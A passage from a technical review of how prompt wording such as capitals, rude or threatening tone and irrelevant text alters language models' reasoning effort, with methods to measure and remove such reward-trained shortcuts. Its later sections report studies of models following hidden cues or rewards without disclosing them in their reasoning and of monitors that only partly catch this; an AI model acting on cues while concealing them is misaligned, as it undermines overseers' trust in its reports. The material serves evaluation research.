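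The ten runs show that these particular sentences had different effects. They are not ten independent tests of tone, because Flash Lite gave the same results in every run and the other models' runs repeated the same questions with the same prefixes. To show that rudeness itself has an effect, the researchers would need to test many rude sentences, preferably ones that make the same requests as their polite counterparts.

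### Politeness and emotion without requests

Some experiments use prefixes that express a tone without asking for more or less work, but they have measured only accuracy. The best-known, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), tested GPT-4o ten times on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five versions. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?", and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy was 80.8% for the very polite questions and 84.8% for the very rude ones.

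This is a difference of two questions out of 50. The prompts also told GPT-4o to reply with only a letter, so the difference cannot have come from the model writing out more reasoning for one tone than for another.

The effect also did not last. In a second paper called *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) reported that when they repeated the test in February 2026, GPT-4o scored 82.2% on the very polite questions and 82.6% on the very rude ones. Neutral questions, which had scored in the middle the first time, now scored lowest, at 80.4%. The same paper tested seven tones on 570 MMLU questions, and the best and worst tones varied by model.

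| Model | Most accurate tone | Least accurate tone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 81.3% | Threatening, 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | Neutral, 82.4% | Threatening, 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.7% | Neutral, 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 73.0% | Sycophantic, 60.5% |

These threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you", did not ask for speed or care. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell on the other three models, which is evidence against the idea that threats generally improve accuracy by making models work more carefully. But the large fall on GPT-5-nano may depend on the set-up. In the later experiment on computing cost, which used a different threat and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-5-nano scored 86.9% under threat and 86.4% with the neutral prefix.

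Older results also leave the direction of the effect unclear. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) summarises research in English, Chinese and Japanese in which impolite prompts generally lowered accuracy, very polite ones did not reliably raise it, and the best level of politeness depended on the language. Dobariya and Kumar point out that the rudest prompt in that research was harsher than theirs, and that GPT-4 scored about the same with the rudest prompt (76.5%) as with the politest (75.8%).

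EmotionPrompt (2023) popularised adding emotional sentences to prompts to improve test scores. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* tests the idea more broadly and more sceptically, using three models and six sets of questions that range from school mathematics to medical exams and social reasoning. The researchers put one sentence before each question, expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger. The sentence had to leave the question's facts and difficulty unchanged, which makes these prompts close to counterfactual prompt pairs.

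The changes in accuracy were mostly small. They varied more on social questions, where a speaker's feelings could plausibly matter, than on school mathematics or the medical exam. On the medical questions, the researchers also varied the strength of the emotion, with sentences such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". The stronger versions made only a modest further difference. On a sample of these questions, sentences written by people had broadly the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

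An average near zero can hide effects on individual questions. The researchers trained a small separate network to choose an emotion for each question, using records of which emotions had led to correct answers. Its choices improved accuracy more reliably than using any one emotion throughout. Averages could hide effects on effort too. If a hypothetical cue added 300 tokens on half of the tasks and removed 300 on the other half, ΔE would be zero even though the cue changed effort on every task. Studies of effort should therefore report how the cue effect varies across tasks as well as its average.

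### Developers' advice on emphasis

Developers' guidance covers the wording closest to pure emphasis, but without a published test. A November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still advises softening "CRITICAL: You MUST" lines to "Use this tool when..." for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic says these models respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier ones did.

These two lines differ in more than capitals, because "You MUST" also leaves less room for judgment than a plain instruction. A model that calls the tool in doubtful cases may be taking the obligation literally rather than responding to the capitals. Testing "you must" and a plain command, each in capitals and in lower case, would separate the two effects.

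The rest of the page suggests that emphasis is only one cause of overuse. Anthropic also warns that "If in doubt, use [tool]" leads to too many calls, though that line has no words in capitals. One of its sample prompts for formatting still contains "DO NOT" and "NEVER", so the company does not seem to regard capitals as harmful everywhere.

The advice on checking also varies between models. Anthropic recommends asking most Claude models to verify their answer before finishing, because this catches errors. For Claude Opus 5, it recommends removing the request, because the model already checks its work and the request adds tokens and delay. At medium effort or above, instructing Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking. So the same sentence can have different effects on models from one developer, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

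Anthropic has also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models. This fits the idea that newer models need less insistence, but the cut removed instructions and examples along with any emphasis, and greatly shortened the prompt, so it can't show which of these changes mattered.

In its guidance, Anthropic also suggests that removing Markdown (symbols for headings and bold text) from a prompt can reduce the amount of it in the response. The layout of a prompt may therefore influence the layout of the answer even when the user has not asked for a format. Anthropic gives no measurements for this either.

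### Irrelevant text

Irrelevant text is a surface cue with a large effect on effort, even though it contains no request or sign of importance. In the main experiment of *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov and colleagues put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before the same olympiad problems. The models identified the text as irrelevant, but they all reasoned less.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
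|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |

Mathematical lemmas and proofs had an effect similar to Shakespeare's on the two models that the researchers tested with them. An earlier, unrelated question in the same conversation could shorten reasoning even more. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it shortened Gemini's reasoning by 74%, though accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

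Most of the lost reasoning came after the model had found an answer. When Qwen3-32B solved easier mathematics problems, the text before its first candidate answer became 12% shorter, while the text after it became 36% shorter. The researchers then took nearly complete reasoning traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no extra text in the prompt and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The partial solution was the same in both conditions, so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop checking.

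Some of that checking was useful. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma's shortened reasoning on the olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt, and to 71.8% after they removed it. The irrelevant text therefore seems to have reduced both the number of checks and their quality. Shorter reasoning did most of its harm on medium and hard problems and made little difference on easy ones.

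A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%. An emphatic prefix is usually much shorter, but comparing it with no prefix could still mix the effect of emphasis with that of added text. A calm prefix of the same length is a better control. More text doesn't always reduce reasoning, though. Anthropic notes that Claude may think more often than developers want when the system prompt is large or complex.

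### Why these tests cannot identify the cause

Irrelevant text in prompts led models to do less work, and the task did not warrant the reduction, since the text asked for nothing and the models performed worse. The published evidence on emphatic phrasing is weaker on both points, because the studies that measured effort combined tone with requests, and the studies that left out requests measured only accuracy.

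Testing a finished model cannot show that reward training caused a cue effect, because the model's responses depend only on its current weights, its settings and the prompt. Two models with identical weights would respond identically to every test prompt, even if one had acquired the effect in pretraining and the other in reward training.

Kumar and Dobariya nevertheless link tone sensitivity to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of reward training that uses people's judgments. They rely on earlier work for this link and did not test it. They say this training exposes models to many conversations between people, in which tone predicts the right style of reply. That describes pretraining better than reward training, in which the model learns from scores on its own responses.

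Comparing released models does not show what causes their different reactions to prompt wording. GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano reacted differently to threats, but they probably also differ in size, pretraining data, example answers and rewards, any of which could be responsible. Even a difference between two versions of the same product could come from a change in the system prompt.

Earlier checkpoints are more informative, and Rodionov and colleagues had access to them for Olmo 3. They measured the effect of irrelevant text on MATH-500 after each of three successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training (in which the model learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses), and reinforcement learning.

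| Checkpoint | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after irrelevant text | ΔE | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2,671 | 1,908 | −763 | −29% |
| After preference training | 3,051 | 2,437 | −614 | −20% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3,664 | 2,859 | −805 | −22% |

The earlier checkpoints show that most of the 805-token loss in the final model was present before reinforcement learning, and that the relative loss was largest after supervised fine-tuning. ΔE grew between the last two stages mainly because the model had started to reason longer on every problem. Someone who had tested only the final model might have attributed the whole loss to reinforcement learning.

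This does not completely rule out reward training as the cause. If reward-trained models wrote the example answers for the first stage, Olmo could have copied a habit that came from their rewards. The cue was also irrelevant text that reduced effort, so the effect of emphasis could have a different origin. But the experiment shows how to make the comparison needed for the third claim, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for prompts in capitals.

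## How to detect a learned shortcut

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test whether a cue changes its effort and whether the extra work improves its answers. Finding out whether reward training caused the effect also requires earlier checkpoints, the reward and the training prompts. For most leading models, only the developer has these.

### Writing the prompts

The tester collects tasks whose answers a program can check, then writes several prompts for each task that differ only in the text before the task.

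| Version | Text before the task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Shows the model's usual effort |
| Neutral | "This request is the next one on the list." | Shows the effect of adding any text |
| Emphatic | "THIS REQUEST IS EXTREMELY IMPORTANT!!!" | Contains the cue |
| Effort request | "Check your answer twice before you reply." | Shows whether the test can detect a change in effort |

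The cue effect is then the difference between the emphatic and neutral versions. The text added to each should have the same number of tokens, which may take some adjusting because words in capitals often split into more tokens than the same words in lower case. A fifth version, with the emphatic sentence in lower case, would separate the effect of the capitals from that of the words.

Testing one sentence of each type is not enough, because any difference could come from a quirk of that sentence. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) tested whether a model judged arguments better because of the guidance in its prompts or because the prompts were longer. The test used a long prompt without the guidance, which GPT-5 paraphrased five times.

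A test for a learned shortcut should keep the task itself the same word for word. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), researchers replaced a model's earlier reasoning with a paraphrase of about the same length and measured how much reasoning followed. The median change in length over 65 pairs was +0.7%, with a 95% interval from −8.2% to +9.7%, so the experiment could not rule out an effect of several percent. But successes fell from 68 out of 69 to 59 out of 69, so the paraphrases had probably lost something the model needed.

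Before trusting a difference between two versions, the tester should compare one version with itself. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He studies changes in safety-related behaviour and checks his method on two independent samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Likewise, two sets of runs on the neutral prompts should give a ΔE close to zero.

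Kaplan also tests his method on changes of known strength, which he creates by fine-tuning models on varying amounts of harmful advice. An explicit request for effort, such as "Check your answer twice", is a rougher check of the same type. If that request has no measurable effect, finding no effect from capitals is weak evidence that capitals don't affect effort.

### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should include some where more effort improves the model's answers and some where it doesn't. Human ratings of difficulty are a poor way to sort them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems that experts had rated by how long a developer would need. The rank correlation between rated difficulty and tokens used was only 0.32. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem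 rated at over an hour.

It is better to sort the tasks by whether a longer reasoning limit raises the model's own accuracy, using runs separate from those in the test. If emphasis then adds tokens on tasks the model solves equally well with little reasoning, the extra work is probably unnecessary. If it adds tokens only on tasks where longer reasoning helps, the model may be responding sensibly to both the emphasis and the task.

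### How many runs

Token counts vary between tasks and between runs on the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Comparing two wordings on the same tasks reduces data noise, and averaging several runs reduces prediction noise.

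Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. Lowering the temperature changes the behaviour under test and can make results vary more between questions. In one of his examples with true-or-false questions, lowering it to zero triples the variance that can't be reduced by having the model answer each question more times.

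Because a few very long runs can dominate an average, it helps to compare logarithms. For each task, let

d = ln(tokens with the emphatic text) − ln(tokens with the neutral text).

A 10% rise gives d = ln 1.1 ≈ 0.095, whether the model started from 500 tokens or 50,000. If d has a standard deviation of s across tasks, then detecting an average difference of δ takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

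pairs. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists. With s = 0.5 and δ = 0.095, n is about 216. The table shows how quickly this number grows for smaller effects and noisier tasks.

| Rise in tokens to detect | Pairs needed if s = 0.5 | Pairs needed if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 824 | 3,297 |
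| 10% | 216 | 864 |
| 20% | 59 | 236 |

The results from Bai and colleagues suggest that 0.5 is reasonable for a typical agent task. They ran each model four times on each problem, and on average the longest run used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. If the logarithms of the token counts are roughly normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 for a single run and 0.48 for the difference between two runs.

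But they also found runs on the same task that differed by up to 30-fold. Since ln 30 is about 3.4, one such pair among 216 would shift the average by 0.016, a sixth of the effect the test is meant to detect. If large gaps were common enough to double s, the test would need 864 pairs. A tester can estimate s beforehand from the null test.

Part of this variation arises because the agent software resends the whole history to the model at every step, so a long file that the agent reads early on adds to the token total many times. Counting only the tokens the model writes gives a better measure of effort.

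More runs per task can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. Suppose s² = 0.25, of which 0.23 is prediction noise and 0.02 reflects real differences in the cue effect between tasks. With four runs per wording, the noise falls to 0.0575 and the total to 0.0775, so 67 tasks give the same precision as 216 tasks with one run per wording. But this takes 536 runs instead of 432.

Several wordings of one task don't count as separate tasks, because their results tend to be correlated. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but treats the question as the unit of analysis. For a set of reading questions, many of which shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error.

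The test should also report the change in accuracy, which is harder to measure than the change in tokens. If one wording succeeds and the other fails on 10% of tasks, detecting a 2-point change in accuracy takes about 1,950 pairs. A test with 216 pairs could find a clear rise in tokens but miss a real improvement in accuracy. If accuracy seems unchanged, the tester should report the largest improvement consistent with the data, as Kaplan recommends for any finding of no change.

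An average of logarithms measures the typical proportional change, not the change in total token use. If emphasis occasionally sent an agent into a very long run and otherwise had no effect, the average of d would barely move while total token use rose. Reporting the average token count as well would reveal this increase.

### Comparing checkpoints

To test whether reward training caused the effect, a developer can run the same prompts on the finished model and on a checkpoint from just before reward training. As a control, the developer can repeat reward training from that checkpoint on the same tasks, but with the cue added to prompts at random. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with an untrained model and a model trained without cues.

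Suppose the emphatic text adds 5% to the token count before reward training, 25% after the original run and 8% after the control run. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so they can be compared directly: 1.25 / 1.08 ≈ 1.16. About 16% of extra effort then depends on where the cue appeared in the training data. (These numbers are invented.)

Proportional changes are useful here because reward training often makes all reasoning longer. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints, this lengthening increased ΔE in tokens, although the relative effect barely changed.

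Detecting a 10% difference between two models' cue effects takes about 432 pairs per model, roughly twice as many as measuring one model's effect. Both versions of the training also need several random seeds.

The developer could build the control data by removing the emphasis from the prompts that have it and adding it to the same number of randomly chosen prompts. This keeps the cue equally common, so it isn't unfamiliar to the model at the end of training.

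With a learned reward model, however, placing emphasis at random removes only one possible cause of the link. If the reward model rewards length more when a prompt is emphatic, the control run will create the link too. The developer could remove this cause as well by having the reward model score each response against the prompt without the emphasis.

Testing the model with reasoning on and off is also useful, because a cue's effect on the length or layout of answers could appear in only one setting. Kaplan found such a difference for harmful behaviour, though not for effort, by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varying the harmful share. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

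### Testing the reward

A two-by-two test shows whether the reward favours fuller answers more when the prompt is emphatic. The tester takes a full answer and a short answer to the same task and scores both under each wording. The quantity of interest is

[R(cue, full) − R(cue, short)] − [R(plain, full) − R(plain, short)],

where R is the reward. This estimates the extra value of length on emphatic prompts, the γ from the earlier formula, multiplied by the difference in length. Here is an invented example.

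| Prompt | Reward for full answer | Reward for short answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Plain | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

The result is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The reward model's general preference for fuller answers (0.2) cancels out, and so does the 0.1 that even the short answer gains from the emphatic prompt. Many developers train reward models so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer. If this model was trained that way, its scores imply that raters would choose the full answer about 62% of the time under the emphatic prompt and 55% under the plain one.

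OpenAI's audit of the creature words only compared outputs with and without them. It did not score the same outputs under different system prompts.

Both answers should be correct and come from the plain prompt, because an answer to the emphatic prompt might begin "Since this is important", which would fit that prompt better than the plain one. The tester should also try several types of fuller answer, because a reward model might score an extra check highly but penalize padding.

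When a language model lengthens or shortens an answer, it can change other things too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) mentions a correction called double rewriting, from earlier work by Reber and colleagues. Double rewriting compares two versions that have both been through the rewriter, so that its side effects appear in both. The two-by-two test is less vulnerable to these side effects because the same two answers appear under both wordings, so any fixed flaw in either one cancels out.

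One pair of answers proves little, so the tester would average the result over a few hundred tasks. Because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, it helps to divide the result by the typical spread of rewards among answers to one prompt, as GRPO does. An automatic checker that looks only at the final answer will give a result of zero. If a model trained with such a checker still shows a cue effect, the cause must be the tasks or earlier training.

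### Checking the training prompts

For each training prompt, the developer can record whether it contains the cue, how much accuracy improves with longer reasoning, and how many tokens each response used and what reward it earned. The developer should first compare how often the cue appears on tasks that need effort with how often it appears on other tasks, both overall and within each data source. If 5% of all prompts contain words in all capitals, this could mean that a few users in every source type that way, or that one set of hard exercises has "ATTENTION" in its template.

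The developer should then compare longer and shorter responses to the same prompt. Hard prompts tend to produce both long responses and low rewards, which would distort a comparison across prompts. Suppose the longer half of the responses earns 0.08 more reward than the shorter half on emphatic prompts, but only 0.02 more on plain ones. Training is then likely to increase effort more on emphatic prompts. The gap could arise because those tasks are harder or because the reward model scores responses to emphatic prompts differently, and the developer can use the two-by-two test to distinguish these causes.

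This check can also count against a suspected cue. If capitals are equally common on both types of task and longer responses earn no more reward when capitals are present, reward training probably didn't create the link, although it may have strengthened one that came from pretraining.

### Searching for unsuspected cues

All these tests start from a known cue. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for unknown cues using only a model's outputs. They looked for system prompts that change the model's results even though their content is unrelated to the task.

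A second model wrote 24 candidate prompts, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The researchers scored the rest on training questions, kept the best five and had the second model write 24 variations of them. After three rounds, they picked the prompt that scored best on separate validation questions and tested it on new questions.

With Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven sets of questions, compared with 60.1% for the best standard prompt and 68.0% for prompts optimized for each task. On three smaller models, they did slightly worse than the best alternative. The search could also find prompts that steered other behaviour. In one multiple-choice test, a group of unrelated prompts made OLMo-3-7B choose the first option on 58% of the questions, compared with 36% when it was directly told to choose it.

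Prompts did not always need to make sense to work. On difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B was about as accurate with prompts made mostly of gibberish (55.2%) as with readable ones (54.4%). But gibberish prompts made it choose the first option only 57% of the time, compared with almost 100% for readable prompts.

The prompts rarely worked on other tasks. On GSM8K, OLMo scored 14.2% with a prompt the search had found for medical questions, compared with 89.7% with the prompt found for GSM8K. Some of this gap may be due to format, since a prompt tuned for multiple-choice questions could lead the model to answer arithmetic problems with a letter.

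A tester could find cues that affect effort by running the same search with token counts in place of accuracy. This would avoid the need for labelled questions, which Batorski and colleagues list as a limitation, because counting tokens needs no labels. The filter would have to reject words such as "carefully" and "verify", or the search would mostly turn up explicit requests for effort.

The best prompt would also need a fresh test, because the search tries up to 96 prompts and the best of them can look effective by chance. If no prompt had any effect and the tester measured each on a separate set of 216 pairs with s = 0.5, the best would still appear to raise the token count by about 9%.

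A search of this type may find wording that influences a model but that no user would type. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, start from realistic inputs instead. They had a language model read 30 examples of a task, such as loan applications, and suggest attributes that might affect decisions. It then wrote versions of each application with more or less of an attribute. They discarded 42% of the suggested attributes after a check, mainly because the edits also changed something else. They tested the rest on increasingly large samples and dropped unpromising ones early, which reduced the computation by about a third.

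Using this process, researchers found that two Gemma models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the tone was formal, though tone rarely appeared as a justification in the models' reasoning. The researchers also planted hidden biases in one model through its system prompt, and their method detected 85% of them. They note that other measurements could replace the yes-or-no decision, so a tester could count tokens instead.

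Testing many cues requires a stricter significance threshold. At the 5% level, 20 cues with no effect would produce one false alarm on average. Arcuschin and colleagues divide 5% by the number of attributes, which gives 0.25% for 20 cues. At that threshold, detecting a 10% rise in tokens takes about 411 pairs per cue, compared with 216 at the 5% level.

### Looking at internal features

A developer can also look for cues inside the model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks down a model's internal state into a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as legal language. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward model and examines which features are activated by the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt.

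This can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar tool to examine preference data that Anthropic collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. Alongside safety-related features, the researchers found "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". They also found that rejected responses tended to be longer than preferred ones. In part of the data, raters consistently chose an unhelpful response over a harmful one. Refusals are presumably shorter, so the difference in length may only reflect that choice.

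For effort, the developer would record which features are active while the model reads each training prompt, then look for those that predict longer responses among tasks of similar difficulty. One might be a feature that responds to capitals. This would show only a correlation, so the developer would have to confirm it with counterfactual prompt pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) proposes monitoring, during reward training, the features that reward models rely on too heavily. This might catch a shortcut as it forms, but the paper suggests it only as future work. No one seems to have applied any of these methods to emphasis and effort.

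### What the model's reasoning reveals

Reading a model's reasoning takes much less work than running hundreds of pairs, but the reasoning often leaves out a cue that affected the answer. In one test by Arcuschin and colleagues, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

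Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to train a model to disclose when a cue in the prompt influenced its answer. Their cues pointed to wrong answers, for example "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning that explicitly gave a cue as the reason for the answer, which they call *verbalization fine-tuning*. Then they used GRPO to reward the model for following cues, most of which had not appeared in the fine-tuning.

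After reward training, the model followed the cues almost every time, with or without the fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning changed what it disclosed. The table gives results for cues that were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Influence disclosed before reward training | Influence disclosed after it | Responses that followed a cue without disclosing it, after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
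| Standard | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| With verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Reward training alone barely increased how often the model disclosed the cues' influence, even though it had come to depend on them. Because the fine-tuning comes before reward training, the method can help a developer but not someone auditing a finished model. Late in reward training, the fine-tuned model claimed to be influenced almost every time, and it sometimes used similar language on prompts without a cue. Turpin and colleagues tested only one small model, and their new cues resembled the old ones.

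Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied cues closer to ordinary use. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked them about a related issue. The information appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

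Across these conditions, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference. For all 15 models, outputs less often included a stated decision to adapt the answer when the cue came from a tool, and also when the preference had to be inferred. The share of answers that followed the cue without such a statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message.

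A second model that read the transcripts was only moderately good at detecting answers that followed a cue. Given one such transcript and one from the comparison group, it scored the first higher 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning raised this by one or two percentage points for cues in the user's message and made no clear difference for cues from tools. Telling the 15 models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably improve detection.

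The cue may not have influenced some of the silent answers. Each issue had two sides, and the researchers tested cues for both, so a model that always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue. But a model's answers vary between runs, so it could still have taken a side by chance.

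A cue may therefore have affected a model that doesn't mention it, and the model isn't necessarily hiding anything. Models may mention cues even less often when the cues affect effort. The cues in these studies suggested an answer, whereas capitals could lead a model to keep checking without any step in its reasoning where they would come up. Only comparing prompts with and without the capitals can show whether they mattered.

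Mentioning a cue does not prove that it influenced the model either. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's background in loan decisions and called it irrelevant. But if counterfactual pairs have already shown that a cue has an effect, the model's reasoning can help interpret it. A model that writes "the user says this is critical, so a mistake could be costly" may be treating emphasis as evidence about stakes, which would make the extra effort easier to justify.

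## How to remove a learned shortcut

A good repair brings the cue effect down to about zero, while effort still rises with difficulty, with requests for effort, and with real information about stakes, such as a statement that a nurse will use the answer to set a dose. Checking the cue effect alone is not enough, because a model that writes 600 tokens for every prompt has no cue effect either. The table shows invented token counts for a good repair and a blunt one.

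| Prompt | Before repair | Good repair | Blunt repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, plain | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Easy task, emphatic | 1,400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Easy task, effort request | 1,500 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Easy task, serious consequences stated | 1,300 | 1,300 | 600 |
| Hard task, plain | 4,000 | 4,000 | 600 |

"About zero" also needs a margin of error. If 216 prompt pairs show no average difference and the log difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the true effect could still be about 7% in either direction. With 824 pairs, the margin shrinks to about 3.5%.

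### Balancing the training prompts

The simplest way to fix the data is to include every training task twice, once with the cue and once without it. The cue then no longer predicts whether a task needs effort. In the toy model, the cue originally appeared on 90% of the tasks that needed effort and 10% of the others. With the duplicated tasks, it appears on half of each group, and the first update changes as follows.

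| Prompt | Share of prompts | Δ | Push on w_t | Push on w_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs effort, has cue | 25% | +0.4 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Needs effort, no cue | 25% | +0.4 | +0.025 | 0 |
| Needs no effort, has cue | 25% | −0.4 | 0 | −0.025 |
| Needs no effort, no cue | 25% | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.05 | 0 |

The push on the cue falls from 0.04 to zero, while the push on real need stays at 0.05.

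Balancing the prompts prevents a link better than it removes one. Suppose the model has already had one update on the original data, so that w_t is 0.5 and w_c is 0.4. On the balanced prompts, the push on w_c is only −0.0035, less than a tenth of the push that created the link. A developer may do better to return to the checkpoint from before reward training and retrain with balanced prompts.

Balancing also works less well if needless effort doesn't reduce reward, because easy prompts then no longer weaken an existing link between the cue and effort. Developers who reward only correct answers would therefore need to combine balancing with a penalty for wasted effort.

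In the tag experiment by Yang and colleagues, needless searches largely disappeared when the cue's correlation with factual questions was lowered to 70%, so approximate balance may be enough to prevent a shortcut. The answer tags still lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.0 points at 70%, compared with 11.8 points after training at 100% correlation. At 50%, the model scored 0.4 points higher with the tags than without them. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between 70% and 50% could be chance.

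A developer should balance only wording that carries no information. Adding "a patient will receive this dose" to random arithmetic exercises would teach the model to ignore a sentence that ought to matter. The developer should also vary the emphatic wording, since a model that learns to ignore one sentence in capitals may still react to another.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Rewriting is harder when the emphasis runs through a long user message. *Group-robust training* leaves the prompts alone and changes how much each one counts. The developer sorts them into four groups by whether the task needs effort and whether the prompt has the cue. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all prompts. Group-robust training, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

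R_max = max over groups g of R_g.

In the toy model, the loss is the reward the model misses by choosing the wrong level of effort. The groups look like this after one update on the original data.

| Group | Share of prompts | Chance of high effort | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs effort, has cue | 45% | 71% | 0.116 |
| Needs effort, no cue | 5% | 62% | 0.151 |
| Needs no effort, has cue | 5% | 60% | 0.239 |
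| Needs no effort, no cue | 45% | 50% | 0.200 |

The average loss is only 0.162 because easy emphatic prompts, which have a higher loss, are too rare to raise it much. Another ordinary update would increase w_c by 0.032, while an update based only on the worst group would decrease it by 0.096. In practice, training shifts weight towards the worst group gradually, so that one small group doesn't determine a whole update.

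This method requires a loss that penalizes wasted effort. If the reward depends only on correctness, the loss on both easy groups is zero, and the hard plain prompts have the highest loss. Giving those prompts more weight raises effort in general but leaves w_c unchanged, because they do not contain the cue.

The developer also has to know the cue in advance and be able to measure how much effort a task needs. A group can have the highest loss because its tasks are beyond the model, so the developer should compare each group's reward with the best the model can achieve on it. Giving exceptions too much weight could also make the model put too little effort into hard tasks with emphatic prompts, much as many counter-examples lowered GPT-2's reward in the experiment by Cruz and colleagues. Yang and colleagues use the worst-group idea to define the problem, but they test a change to the reward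 as the remedy.

### Separating length from quality

Neither change to the data helps if the reward model rewards length more on emphatic prompts. For a known cue, the most direct solution is to remove the emphasis from the reward model's input. This reduces γ, the extra reward for length on emphatic prompts, to zero, but leaves a general preference for length.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for reducing a reward model's preference for longer answers. The researchers trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a second with only 560 million. They added random noise to the smaller model's input so that it could detect an answer's length but little of its meaning. They multiplied the two models' predictions during training, then discarded the smaller model and used only the main one for PPO.

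Multiplying the predictions amounts to adding their log-odds. Suppose the small model gives the longer of two answers log-odds of 2, and the main model has no preference yet. If raters preferred the longer answer, the combined prediction is already 88% correct, so the training signal to the main model is only 0.12, compared with 0.5 if it were training alone. If raters preferred the shorter answer, the signal is 0.88. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that length cannot explain. (The log-odds of 2 is an invented figure.)

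The method reduced length bias but did not remove it. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, answers from a model based on Alpaca averaged 513 in length before PPO. The average rose to 689 after PPO with an ordinary reward model and to 586 with the new one. Human judges compared the two, and the new one had a win rate of 57.5%, counting ties as half a win. But across three reward models, the rank correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.39 to 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.24, and from 0.18 to 0.14. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains and that they had few human comparisons.

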